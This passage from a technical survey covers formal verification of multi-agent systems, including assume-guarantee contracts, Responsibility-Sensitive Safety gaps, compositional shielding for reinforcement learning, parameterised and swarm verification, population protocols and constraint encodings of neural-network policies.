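If the pair has the property, a suitable assumption always exists, because a complete description of *M*<sub>2</sub> can serve as *A*. But using that description saves no work, since *M*<sub>1</sub> must then be checked against all of *M*<sub>2</sub>. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) point out in *Learning to divide and conquer* that a useful assumption must be more abstract than *M*<sub>2</sub> and still strong enough for *M*<sub>1</sub> to ensure *P*. If each agent has 1,000 states, a joint search may have to cover 1,000,000 combinations. With a five-state assumption, each of the two checks covers at most 5,000, apart from the few extra states needed to track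 *P*.

The idea developed over about fifteen years. Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a version in 1981 for processes that exchange messages. In 1983, Cliff Jones introduced "rely" and "guarantee" conditions for programs that share memory. Amir Pnueli published a version in 1984 for temporal logic, which can express what always or eventually happens. In 1995, Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport worked out conditions under which contracts may depend on one another in a circle.

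### A safe gap between cars

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules are meant to ensure that a car that follows them never causes an accident, and that no accidents happen if every car follows them. They are not meant to guarantee that a car will never be in an accident, because a car with others on every side cannot stop one of them from hitting it.

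They wanted a proof because the statistical alternative takes so much driving. They estimated that showing a car's decisions cause no more than one fatality in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and that the driving would have to be repeated whenever the planning software changed. With a contract, new software only has to meet the same terms as the old, and the rest of the proof remains valid.

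The rule for following another car is a contract of this kind. The follower assumes that the leader never brakes harder than some limit *B*. It guarantees to keep a gap from which it can stop in time, and to brake at a rate of at least *b* whenever the gap becomes too small. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula for the gap, which in slightly simplified notation is

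*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the follower's speed, *u* is the leader's speed, *ρ* is the follower's reaction time, and *a* is the follower's maximum permitted acceleration before it reacts.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The follower takes 1 second to react, does not accelerate during that second, and then brakes at no less than 6 m/s². The leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The required gap is then

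20 + 20² / (2 × 6) − 20² / (2 × 8) = 20 + 33.3 − 25 = 28.3 m

The follower travels 20 m before it reacts and another 33.3 m while braking, and the leader travels 25 m before it stops. If the leader brakes more gently than 8 m/s², it is further along the road at every moment than in this worst case, so a gap that is safe in the worst case is also safe in all the others.

For this to extend from two cars to a line of any length, each car must also guarantee that it never slows down faster than 8 m/s². Car 3 can then assume about car 2 what car 2 assumes about car 1, and so on down the line. A crash could stop car 2 much faster than its brakes could, but car 2 never runs into car 1, so car 3 doesn't have to allow for that. The same argument applies to each car that follows, so a proof for a thousand cars doesn't require examining their joint states.

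*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains formal proofs of the RSS rules, including one for two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane and one for two cars approaching each other in one lane, where both have to brake. With the figures above, each approaching car would need 53.3 m to stop, so they would have to start reacting when they were still 106.7 m apart.

The proof holds only if the assumption does. Some cars can brake at about 10 m/s² on a dry road. A leader braking that hard from 20 m/s stops within 20 m instead of 25 m, which raises the required gap to 33.3 m. A follower that had kept a gap of 28.3 m would hit the stationary leader at about 7.7 m/s (28 km/h), even though it had met its contract.

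Assuming less about the leader is safer but requires a longer gap between cars. If each car is 5 m long, increasing the gap from 28.3 to 33.3 m reduces the maximum flow at this speed from about 2,160 to about 1,880 cars an hour in each lane.

### Traffic jams that break no contract

The car-following rule prevents collisions but does not otherwise constrain how the traffic behaves. For example, a line of stationary cars satisfies it, because the required gap at zero speed is zero.

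Traffic can stop without any obstacle, as Sugiyama and colleagues showed in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks* (2008). They put 22 cars on a circular track 230 m around and asked the drivers to cruise at about 30 km/h. Traffic flowed freely at first, but small differences in speed grew until some cars had to stop. The jam moved backwards around the ring at about 20 km/h, as cars drove off at its front and others joined at its back.

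The experiment does not show what cars that follow RSS would do. Each driver had about 10.5 m of road, which left a gap of roughly 6 m between cars. With the braking figures used above, the rule requires 9.8 m at 30 km/h, so cars that followed it could have driven around this ring at most at about 19 km/h. Whether they would then jam depends on how strongly each car reacts when the one ahead slows down. The contract allows every car to slow slightly more than the one ahead, which makes a small disturbance grow as it passes down the line, or slightly less, which makes it die out.

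A contract therefore contains less information than a policy, which also makes it easier to reason with. The jam may well follow from the drivers' full policies, but nobody can derive it or rule it out from the contract alone. Someone who cares about traffic flow needs either a further contract limiting how strongly each car may react or an analysis of the policies themselves.

### Learning the assumption automatically

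Engineers used to write assumptions by hand, which limited how much they could use the method. Păsăreanu and colleagues automated the work with L\*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that reconstructs an unknown finite automaton from examples. An automaton here is a small machine that accepts some sequences of actions and rejects others. The target is the weakest assumption, which accepts exactly those behaviours of the surroundings under which *M*<sub>1</sub> still ensures *P*. The procedure runs as follows:

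1. L\* generates short sequences of actions. For each one, a model checker determines whether *M*<sub>1</sub> ensures *P* when its surroundings behave in exactly that way.
2. L\* builds a candidate assumption *A* from the answers.
3. The model checker tests whether *M*<sub>1</sub> ensures *P* under *A*. If not, *A* allows too much, and L\* uses the counterexample to build a new candidate.
4. Otherwise, the model checker tests whether *M*<sub>2</sub> satisfies *A*. If it does, the proof is complete.
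5. If *M*<sub>2</sub> violates *A*, the model checker replays the violating sequence on *M*<sub>1</sub>. Either *P* fails, and the procedure has found a real error, or *P* survives, in which case *A* was too strict and L\* revises it.

Each candidate assumption has more states than the one before. If the weakest assumption has *n* states, L\* produces at most *n* − 1 incorrect candidates, so the procedure always ends with either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample. It applies to safety properties of finite-state systems.

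The worked example is a communication channel with two components. Input accepts an item, sends it on and waits for an acknowledgement. Output receives the item, delivers it and acknowledges. The property is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input. The first candidate that L\* produced let Output acknowledge at any time but never deliver. It failed because Output could acknowledge an item without delivering it, and Input would then accept the next one too early. The second candidate forbade Output to acknowledge an item directly after receiving it, and it passed both tests.

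When Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced Output with a version that could receive several items before delivering one, the second candidate was too strict. Output could now break the assumption, but only through a sequence that Input would never take part in, since Input waits for an acknowledgement before sending again. L\* needed two more rounds to find an assumption that allowed for this.

### Contracts that depend on each other

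In the line of cars, each contract depends only on the car ahead, but agents often depend on each other. Suppose two cars drive side by side, and each guarantees to stay in its lane as long as the other has done so, since it might have to swerve if the other did. The argument that neither will leave its lane looks circular, because each car's good behaviour depends on the other's. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (2010) warns that rules for this kind of reasoning can be delicate.

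In this case the argument is sound, because each guarantee refers to what the other car has done so far. At the start, both cars are in their lanes. If both have stayed there up to step *t*, then both assumptions have held, so under their contracts both cars also stay in their lanes at step *t* + 1. By induction, they stay there at every step.

The delay of one step is essential. Suppose instead that each of the two robots guarantees to stay out of the doorway whenever the other stays out at the same moment. If both enter together, each robot's assumption that the other stays out is false, so neither has broken its contract even though they collide.

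Induction over time does not work for liveness, because when a liveness property is violated, there is no first step at which something goes wrong. Suppose two cars meet at a junction, and each guarantees to move eventually if the other eventually moves. If both stand still forever, neither assumption is true, so both cars keep their contracts even though neither gets through.

A deadline alone doesn't solve this. If each car guarantees only that it will move within a minute after the other moves, both can wait forever, because the induction has no starting point. One of them has to make an unconditional guarantee, for example that the car that arrived first will go first, within ten seconds. The other can then rely on that guarantee, and the reasoning is no longer circular. Păsăreanu and colleagues use a circular rule with a similar safeguard. The first component appears at both ends of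 the rule's chain of reasoning, and at one end it must provide what the last component needs without assuming anything.

### Shields for agents that learn

All of this assumes that someone can describe how each agent behaves. In reinforcement learning, an agent finds its policy by trial and error, guided by rewards, so there is no finished policy to check at the start. A shield doesn't need one, because it blocks any action that would break the specification, both during training and afterwards. If the model behind the shield is correct, the agent can take only safe actions, whatever it learns.

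A single shield that sees everything and approves every joint action would require the agents to communicate constantly, and computing it runs into state explosion. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, give each agent its own shield instead. Their main test is a platoon of cars, each of which sees only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Once a second, each car chooses to accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 2 m/s² or do neither. Every gap must stay between 0 and 200 m.

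Requiring each car only to keep its distance from the car ahead did not work. Only the rearmost car could have a shield, because any other car might be hit from behind, and a damaged car could no longer control its distance to the car ahead. The problem was solved by letting each car assume that the car behind will not hit it. The rearmost car needs no such assumption, and each car's guarantee justifies the assumption made by the car ahead of it. Brorholt and colleagues insist on such an order because they regard circular reasoning as generally unsound.

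They tried to compute a single shield for three cars and gave up after 12 hours, with less than 3 per cent of the work done. With the maximum gap reduced to 50 m, computing the single shield took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for the separate shields. For the full range of gaps, computing one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for every learning car in a platoon of ten.

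The other test is a chemical plant with ten production units that supply one another. None of the storage tanks may overflow, and the two units that serve customers may not run empty. One of those two units cannot guarantee by itself that it won't run empty, because its outside supplier delivers too little to meet the highest demand. It can do so if the units upstream also guarantee not to run empty, so each unit relies on the guarantees of those before it. Computing all the shields took less than a second.

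The shielded cars had no accidents, but they kept longer gaps. Training aimed to minimise the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds, and the best shielded result for ten cars works out at an average gap of about 29 m. Without shields, the best policy from MAPPO, a widely used learning algorithm, achieved about 19 m. Brorholt and colleagues found that the cars under that policy drove very close together despite the risk of a crash. Since the two results come from different learning algorithms, the 10 m difference is only a rough indication of how much the guarantee widens the gaps. In the chemical plant, shielded agents that learned one after another had a cost of 172, compared with 291 for MAPPO without shields, so a guarantee does not always make the result worse.

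#### Certifying a circle of contracts

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows contracts to depend on each other circularly. It illustrates the need for this with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only (1, 1) is unsafe and (1, 0) earns the highest reward. A shield that must be safe whatever the other agent does has to forbid both agents from choosing 1, which rules out (1, 0). If agent 2 guarantees that it will always choose 0, agent 1 may choose 1.

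To certify a set of guarantees, a program first checks that together they imply the requirement for the whole system. It then takes all joint states in which no agent has broken its guarantee. It removes every state in which it cannot give each agent a list of permitted actions such that all combinations lead only to states still in the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. If the starting state remains, the program accepts the contracts, and each agent's list becomes its shield. The proof is the same induction as for the two cars side by side. The agents start inside the set, and no permitted combination of actions takes them out of it.

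Adalat and colleagues tested this in six simulated environments. The program generated candidate sets of guarantees and kept those it could certify.

| Environment | Requirement | Candidates | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Every gap stays within its limits | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | No agent blocks a route reserved for another | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland | No train gets into a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
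| Level-Based Foraging | No agent tries to collect food that it cannot manage | 4,097 | 390 |
| Pressure Plate | A runner can always get back through the doors | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE | No warehouse robot blocks a loaded one in the queue | 1,369 | 16 |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. If the runner must allow for the others stepping off, it can never safely enter. If they guarantee to stay on their plates until it reaches the goal, its shield can let it through. In exchange, the two holders give up their freedom to move.

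In Connector, Pressure Plate and RWARE, no set of ordinary separate shields could enforce the requirement. Such shields existed in the other three environments, but agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields. The reward of the agents with contracts approached that of a shielded central controller. Agents do not need to communicate while acting, provided each can work out its permitted actions from what it observes. During training, they must occasionally agree on which set of contracts to use.

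The method is less compositional than its name suggests. The shields work separately once they exist, but the program certifies them on a model that contains the joint state of the environment and the progress of every agent's guarantee, so certification still suffers from state explosion. All six environments had only two or three learning agents, and several used very small grids. The training times that Adalat and colleagues report exclude the time needed to build the library of contracts. Brorholt and colleagues avoid the joint model by working only with what each agent can see, but a person then has to find guarantees that can be put in order, a task they describe as "an art".

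Both methods also cover only safety properties. In Flatland, two trains that stop before they meet on a single track are not in a deadlock, and the shields do not require either train to reach its destination. The rewards encourage trains to arrive but do not guarantee that they will.

#### Contracts with deadlines and probabilities

In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026), Klukas and Neary split a team's task into steps. A contract for a step requires some agent to complete it within a time limit, with at least a given probability, from any state in which the step may begin. The time limit makes progress part of the contract, so agents cannot satisfy it by waiting forever. An algorithm assigns the steps to agents, trains the agents, estimates how often they succeed, and reassigns steps they perform poorly.

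In the running example, a knight, a rook and a king move through a maze as they would on a chessboard, pressing plates that open gates so that the king can reach a throne. The king learned to complete one step of the original plan only 1 per cent of the time, so the algorithm switched to another route. At the end of training, the estimated success rates for the six steps of that route ranged from 0.98 to 1, and their product was about 0.96. Even when each contract is good, the guarantee for the whole system weakens as the chain of steps gets longer. A hundred steps with a success rate of 0.99 each would give only 0.37.

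On three other benchmarks, with five training runs each, the teams completed every task in the final evaluation. In timing trials, comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. These results depend on running only one step at a time, which made some runs longer than those of competing methods, and on uninvolved agents being able to stay out of the way. These restrictions remove much of the interaction that makes groups hard to predict. Klukas and Neary acknowledge that the success rates are estimates from test runs. A guarantee would need a proven lower limit on the success rate from the worst starting state.

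Assumptions can also be probabilistic. In *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Low and colleagues, 2024), each of two agents assumes that the other will obey its own rules with high probability. If each agent breaks its rules with a probability of at most 1 per cent, the chance that either does so is at most 2 per cent. This circular reasoning is sound because neither agent can affect how the other moves. Each can keep its own rules whatever the other does, and uses the assumption only to predict the reward they will earn together. Kalagarla and colleagues report nearly optimal rewards, with a tenfold reduction in problem size and computing time. The method requires agents to move independently, so it would not suit cars that could collide.

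### Whether splitting the proof saves work

Contracts are worth using only if the separate checks take less work than one joint check. *Breaking up is hard to do* (Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke, 2008) found that the separate checks usually do not. Cobleigh had helped develop the method for learning assumptions, so the study did not come from opponents of the approach. The researchers tried every way of dividing each system into two parts and checked the parts using automatically generated assumptions. They compared the results with ordinary model checking in two tools, and made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated tasks. Assume-guarantee reasoning could handle larger systems than ordinary model checking in only a few cases, and even then the systems were only a few sizes larger.

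They considered every division into two parts, so an unlucky choice of division cannot explain the result. The size of the assumption may matter more. Păsăreanu and colleagues discuss an example in which a server lets two clients take turns using a resource. An assumption that mentions all eight actions between the clients and the server has eight states, but a much smaller one that leaves out the irrelevant actions is enough. In an earlier case study, choosing the relevant actions by hand had made assume-guarantee checking orders of magnitude faster than joint checking. They then automated this choice with a method that starts with a few actions and adds others only when the proof needs them.

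The times of 78 minutes and 3 seconds that Brorholt and colleagues reported fit this explanation. They supplied a one-line assumption that any driver would recognise, rather than having a program find one, and the cars were similar enough to share one shield. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998) similarly found, in *You assume, we guarantee*, that the method offered no instant solution to large verification problems and that success depended critically on finding suitable simplified models of the components.

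A protocol for committing database transactions provides an example of a good simplification. Several servers each work on part of a transaction, and a coordinator tells them whether to commit or abort it. No server may commit if another aborts. Checking the servers requires only two assumptions about the coordinator: it orders a commit only after all the servers have reported that they are ready, and it never orders both a commit and an abort. The check can leave out how the coordinator keeps track of the reports.

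Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, use a simplified version of this protocol as their running example. They look for a separate invariant for each component under its contract, and by construction these invariants together prove the property for the whole system. They also applied the method to an industrial protocol used at the database company MongoDB. No existing automatic method could find an invariant for the whole protocol, but they found one semi-automatically using contracts.

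## Proving a property for any number of agents

The safe-gap proof holds for any number of cars in a line because each car's contract refers only to the car ahead. But a model checker normally searches the joint states of a fixed number of agents, so a successful check of ten agents does not by itself prove the property for eleven. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) imagine a simple rule that keeps ten flying robots in formation but fails when an eleventh joins. The people checking a swarm often don't know how many robots it will have, because operators deploy swarms of different sizes and some robots fail during use.

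Parameterised verification is the task of proving that a property holds for every number of agents *n*. If each agent has finitely many states, an exhaustive search could in principle determine whether the property holds for any particular *n*, but there are infinitely many values of *n* to check.

### Agents as memory cells

*Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) proved that the general problem is undecidable, even though every system in the family is finite. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) sketches a proof in which a row of agents simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on a long tape of cells. Each agent runs the same small program and acts as one cell. It remembers the symbol on that cell, whether the head is there and, if so, what the machine is about to do. When the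 head moves, the agent passes this information to its left or right neighbour.

If the machine eventually stops, it uses only finitely many cells, so a long enough row of agents reaches the state "stopped". If it runs forever, no row reaches that state. Whether some row reaches "stopped" is therefore undecidable, for the same reason that the fate of patterns in the Game of Life is undecidable.

The construction needs an unlimited number of agents and a way for each agent to tell its neighbours apart, so that every added agent provides more memory. Even simple systems meet these conditions. According to *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013), safety is undecidable for agents that pass a token carrying a single bit around a one-way ring. *On Parameterized Verification Over Tree Topologies* (2026) notes the same for agents that communicate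 in pairs along a tree or a row. One of its examples is a web scraper whose processes start further processes. Decidability also depends on what each agent can do internally. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (2026) lists results that one can decide whether agents ever reach a given state if each has one clock, but not if each has two.

Algorithms can still exist for restricted classes of systems.

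### When a few small systems are enough

For some classes of systems there is a cutoff, a number *c* such that the property holds for *c* agents exactly when it holds for every larger number. Checking the system at each size up to *c* is then enough to determine whether the property holds for every number of agents.

Suppose many robots share the doorway by passing a token around a one-way ring. Only the robot with the token may enter, and the token carries no information. Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues report in *Decidability in Parameterized Verification* that cutoffs for such rings lie between 2 and 5, depending on the property but not on the robots' policy. Aminof and colleagues give a general formula of 2*k*, where *k* is the number of agents that the property mentions at once. "No two robots are ever in the doorway together" mentions two, so checking rings of up to four robots is enough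 to prove it for any number. If each robot has 100 states, four robots have at most 10<sup>8</sup> joint states, compared with 10<sup>20</sup> for ten.

Any two robots in a large ring divide the others into two stretches. Each stretch affects the pair only by taking the token and passing it on after some delay, which a single robot could also do. Four robots are therefore enough, assuming that every robot eventually passes the token on.

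The cutoff method also assumes that the property does not refer to the number of steps, since delays grow with the size of the ring. "Every robot eventually gets the token" can have a cutoff, but "every robot gets the token within ten minutes" cannot have one of this kind. Adding a deadline makes a liveness property testable, but this method can then no longer prove it.

There is no longer a cutoff if the token carries a value, or if the robots in a two-way ring can choose which way to send the token and which side to accept it from. In other systems, a cutoff exists but depends on the policy. Bloem and colleagues cite a cutoff of |*Q*| + 2 for agents that each have |*Q*| states and can make certain moves only if some other agent is in a given state. If each agent has ten states, one would have to check systems of up to 12 agents, and a system of 12 can have 10<sup>12</sup> joint states.

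### Recording only which states are occupied

Another approach is to build one model that represents systems of every size. *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Synchronous Systems* (Emerson and Namjoshi, 1996) does this for a control process and any number of identical user processes that all move in step. A process may check whether any process is in a given state, but not how many are. The abstract model records the state of the control process and the set of user states that at least one user is in. With ten user states, there are 2<sup>10</sup> − 1 = 1,023 such sets, whether the system has ten users or ten million.

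Every run of every real system appears as a path through the abstract model, so if no path violates the property, no system of any size does. Conversely, every finite path corresponds to a run of some real system with enough users. A safety violation takes only finitely many steps, so any safety violation in the abstract model can also occur in a sufficiently large real system.

Infinite paths in the abstract model are less reliable. Suppose that users are either waiting or finished, that at least one waiting user finishes at every step, and that none goes back. The abstract model allows "waiting" to stay occupied forever because it doesn't record how many users are left, whereas a real system would run out of waiting users. For liveness properties, the model checker therefore has to ignore loops in which users keep leaving a state and none enter it. Emerson and Namjoshi gave a test for identifying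 these loops. The whole problem is PSPACE-complete, but they found the method usable on a protocol that controls access to a shared bus.

They also proved that a larger system can do whatever a smaller one can. An added user can copy every move of an existing one, and no process can detect the difference because the rules don't depend on how many users are in a state.

### Emergence thresholds

Some properties hold only if the group is large enough. On a 5-by-5 grid, 25 robots can each have their own cell, but with 26 robots at least two must share. The threshold for the property "some robots share a cell" is therefore 26, and the property holds for every group of that size or larger.

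Kouvaros and Lomuscio turn this idea into a definition. Let *S*(*n*) be the system with *n* identical agents. A property φ is an emergent behaviour if there is a number *t*, the emergence threshold, such that

*S*(*n*) satisfies φ for every *n* ≥ *t*

The properties must have the form "for any *m* different agents, such and such is true", so the shared cell illustrates the definition but cannot be entered into the procedure. The definition does not require φ to fail in smaller groups or to be hard to derive. So a property that holds for every number of agents counts as emergent, and the shared cell would too, although counting the cells is enough to predict it.

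The emergence identification problem is to find a threshold for a given φ and type of agent, or to show that none exists. The threshold need not be the smallest, because every number above a threshold is also a threshold.

The robots in their model move simultaneously on a square grid whose opposite edges are joined. A robot's local state consists of its cell and its private memory. Its next state depends on its own action, the environment, and which actions the robots within range perform, but not on how many robots perform each one. Properties can refer to time and to knowledge. A robot knows something if it is true in every reachable situation where the robot has the same local state.

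As in Emerson and Namjoshi's systems, adding robots can only add possible behaviours. Beyond a certain size, further robots add nothing that φ could detect, so from there on φ either holds at every size or fails at every size. The procedure finds such a size in three steps:

1. **Abstract model.** The computer builds a model that tracks the *m* agents in the property individually, and records only which local states the other agents occupy.
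2. **Pruning.** It unfolds this model into a tree of possible paths and cuts each path off once a cycle has repeated often enough. The permitted number of repetitions depends on how many temporal operators, such as "eventually" and "always", are nested inside one another in φ. Further repetitions make no difference to whether φ is true. The resulting tree is finite.
3. **Counting.** It works out how many agents a real system would need to follow each path. At every step, it compares the number of different transitions out of a local state with the number that led into it, and adds max(0, out − in) agents. It takes the highest total for any path and adds *m*.

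For example, suppose all the unnamed agents start in state *a*. In the first step, some stay in *a* and others move to *b*, which requires two agents. In the second step, the agents in *a* stay there, while some in *b* stay and others move to *c*. One transition led into *b* and two lead out, so the path requires a third agent. If no other path requires more than three and φ mentions two agents, the computed size is five.

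An ordinary model checker then checks φ for exactly that number of agents. If φ holds, that number is an emergence threshold. If φ fails, it also fails for every larger number, so no threshold exists.

#### The Beta protocol

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to a simplified version of Beta, a protocol that is supposed to gather robots in one place. A robot treats another as lost if it was within range one step ago but no longer is. The robot then counts how many of its neighbours can still see the lost one. If that number is less than a limit β, the robot turns around. Otherwise, if it has gained neighbours, it turns 90 degrees in a random direction. If neither rule applies, it moves forward one cell.

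The check used a 5 by 5 grid, a range of one cell and β = 0. The property was that every robot knows it will eventually be permanently connected to every other robot, either directly or through a chain of neighbours. The computed size was 16. The property fails for 16 robots, so it also fails for every larger swarm, which no number of simulations could have established.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio conclude that the robots will not eventually gather in a stable cluster. This conclusion is stronger than the formula supports. The property requires every possible run to reach a point after which the robots can never separate, so a single run that never reaches such a point makes it fail, even though other runs may still end in a stable cluster.

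When β is 0, the first rule, taken literally, never applies, because a count cannot be less than 0. The robots would then never turn around to rejoin a lost neighbour, so it would hardly be surprising that they don't stay together. The result may therefore be weak evidence of how Beta behaves with a higher limit.

Robots in this model can also share a cell, which they must do in any swarm of more than 25. Sharing is needed for the argument that larger swarms can do whatever smaller ones can, because in that argument the extra robots copy others and so are always in the same cells as them. A proof for robots that take up space would need a different argument.

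#### Why the procedure always gives an answer

The procedure always finishes, although parameterised verification is undecidable in general. In the row of memory cells, each new agent adds a place to store information. Here the grid stays the same size however many robots there are, and a robot cannot tell whether one neighbour or fifty are performing an action. Extra robots therefore add no memory, so the swarm cannot simulate a computer with an unlimited tape.

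Proofs that hold for any number of agents have strict requirements. The agents must be identical or belong to a fixed number of types. Each must have finitely many states, and its policy must be fully known. Neural network policies do not meet these requirements without further work, and neither do groups of language models, whose behaviour can also change with the size of the group.

Even when a system meets the requirements, the computation can be too large. A Beta robot must remember both its cell and its direction, which gives at least 100 local states and up to 2<sup>100</sup> − 1, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, sets of occupied states. Sixteen robots can also be placed on 25 cells in about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> ways, although many differ only by swapping robots. Kouvaros and Lomuscio had not implemented the procedure as of 2015.

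*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* implements a method that checks whether a property holds for swarms of any size, and tests it on a swarm protocol called alpha. *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms* extends the method to protocols by which robots agree on an opinion. Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* allows agents to act at random. This makes the problem undecidable, so their program cannot always give an answer.

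### Counting agents instead of naming them

If the agents are identical and anonymous, a verifier only needs to know how many are in each state. Searching backwards over these counts from the unsafe situations can cover all group sizes at once.

Suppose that robots are ready, waiting or faulty, and that they interact in pairs. When two ready robots meet, one starts waiting. When two waiting robots meet, one becomes faulty. To find out whether a group of ready robots can ever produce a fault, we can work backwards from "at least one faulty robot". Just before the first fault, there must have been at least two waiting robots. Before that, there must have been at least one waiting and two ready robots, and before that, at least three ready ones. Going back further only produces larger versions of situations already on the list, so the search ends. Any group of three or more ready robots can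 therefore produce a fault, but a group of two never can.

A search of this kind always ends, because any infinite list of such counts must include one that is at least as large in every position as an earlier one. Esparza explains that the search works even if agents can broadcast messages to all the others, so safety is decidable for these anonymous groups. However, its running time can grow faster than any primitive recursive function, including towers of exponentials of any fixed height. If agents communicate through shared memory that they can lock, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, which is still very hard but much easier than with broadcasts. Liveness is undecidable with broadcasts, according to Bloem and colleagues, but decidable if agents only communicate in pairs.

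#### Population protocols

In a population protocol, anonymous agents, each with a few possible states, meet in random pairs and must eventually agree on the answer to a yes-or-no question about their starting states. A typical question is whether more agents started with "yes" than with "no". Researchers devised the model for networks of very simple mobile sensors, and it also describes chemical reactions.

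One well-known protocol has three states: yes, no and undecided. An undecided agent adopts the opinion of any decided agent it meets. When a yes agent and a no agent meet, one of them becomes undecided. The group soon agrees, but not always on the opinion that most agents started with. If two agents start with yes and one with no, the no agent may make one of the others undecided and then convert it to no. There are then two no agents and one yes agent, and the group can end up agreeing on no.

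Esparza (2021) writes in *Population Protocols* that the first design of a protocol is hardly ever correct. Verifying a protocol means showing that every starting group, of any size, reaches the right answer with probability 1 and then keeps it. Esparza and three colleagues proved in 2015 that this problem is decidable. But the worst-case time for deciding it is related to the Ackermann function, whose value for the inputs 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits.

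Practical tools therefore concentrate on easier cases. In *Towards Efficient Verification of Population Protocols*, Blondin, Esparza and colleagues (2017) identified a class of protocols that can be verified by solving systems of linear constraints. Together, the protocols in this class can answer every question that population protocols can answer. Their program was the first to prove automatically that a protocol always leads to a single agreed answer for each of its infinitely many possible starting groups, but it could not handle many of the protocols designed to be fast or to use few states. A new version released in 2020, Peregrine 2.0, looks for invariants and for quantities that keep shrinking.

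A property of one protocol can be proved without an algorithm that works for every protocol. In *Ripple*, Chen and Huang (2026) used publicly available AI models to write most of a large collection of proofs for the proof checker Lean. About 303,000 lines concern three protocols for finding the majority. For the three-state protocol, they proved that a group of *n* agents very probably agrees within a number of meetings at most proportional to *n* log *n*. The theorem does not establish that the agents agree on the majority. The second protocol always finds the true majority, and they proved that its answer is correct. The third finds it from any starting condition, even if the agents' memories contain errors, and the proof covers every *n* ≥ 4.

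They also proved that no protocol can recover in this way unless it has information about *n*. The theorem for all *n* ≥ 4 therefore covers a family of protocols, each designed for one group size. If somebody adds an agent without updating the others, the theorem no longer applies.

### When some agents do not follow the policy

Most of these methods assume that every agent follows the known policy. Research on distributed computing also covers groups in which up to *t* agents may do anything, including sending different messages to different recipients.

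*Modular Parameterized Model Checking of Threshold-Based Distributed Algorithms* (Eichler and Jacobs, 2026) starts with a simple voting protocol. Each of *n* agents sends a 0 or a 1 to all the others, and an agent accepts a value if it receives at least *n* − *t* votes for it, where *t* is the number of faulty agents. No two honest agents may accept different values. Suppose three agents are faulty. In a group of nine, accepting a value takes six votes. If the six honest agents are split evenly, the faulty ones can all send 0 to one honest agent and 1 to another, and those two accept different values. In a group of ten, accepting a value takes seven votes, at least four of them from honest agents. Accepting both values would therefore take at least eight honest votes, but there are only seven honest agents. The same argument works whenever *n* is greater than 3*t*, so 10 is the smallest emergence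 threshold for three faulty agents.

More complex protocols use this one as a component, and their models soon become too large to check. Eichler and Jacobs replace an already verified component with a single step that all agents take together. For a protocol called king consensus, this reduced the time to check the model for every *n* from 41 seconds to 0.03 seconds. These times exclude showing that the simplified model is faithful to the original, which took 52 seconds when they did it all at once. Working up component by component instead takes about 6 seconds in total for the model checks and faithfulness checks, based on their figures.

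An engineer still has to design each simplified step by hand. Adding such steps makes the general problem undecidable, but it remains decidable if a run can contain at most a fixed number of them. The method does not yet cover protocols that repeat over many rounds.

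## Checking agents whose policies are neural networks

Most proofs about groups of agents start from policies written by hand as lists of rules. If an agent's policy is a trained neural network, its developers know every weight but cannot tell from reading the weights what the agent will do. For small networks, a computer can work this out exactly by turning the network into a set of equations and inequalities.

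### Turning a network into constraints

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit computes a weighted sum *x* of its inputs and passes on an output *y*. In the type of unit that verification tools handle best, the ReLU, *y* equals *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum is linear, but the choice between the two cases is not, so a verifier adds a yes-or-no variable δ. If *x* always lies between −*L* and *U*, four inequalities describe the unit exactly:

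*y* ≥ 0,  *y* ≥ *x*,  *y* ≤ *U*δ,  *y* ≤ *x* + *L*(1 − δ)

With δ = 1, they force *y* to equal *x*, and with δ = 0, they force *y* to be 0. Checking a group of agents then works as follows:

1. Write every agent's network as constraints of this kind.
2. Do the same for the environment, including how the agents' actions change it and what each agent observes afterwards.
3. Make a copy of all these constraints for each time step, and link the copies so that each step starts where the last one ended. This is known as unrolling.
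4. Add the possible starting situations and the opposite of the desired property, for example "at some step, two robots are in the same place".
5. Let a solver look for values that satisfy everything at once. Any solution is a run that violates the property. If there is none, the property holds for that number of steps from every starting situation.

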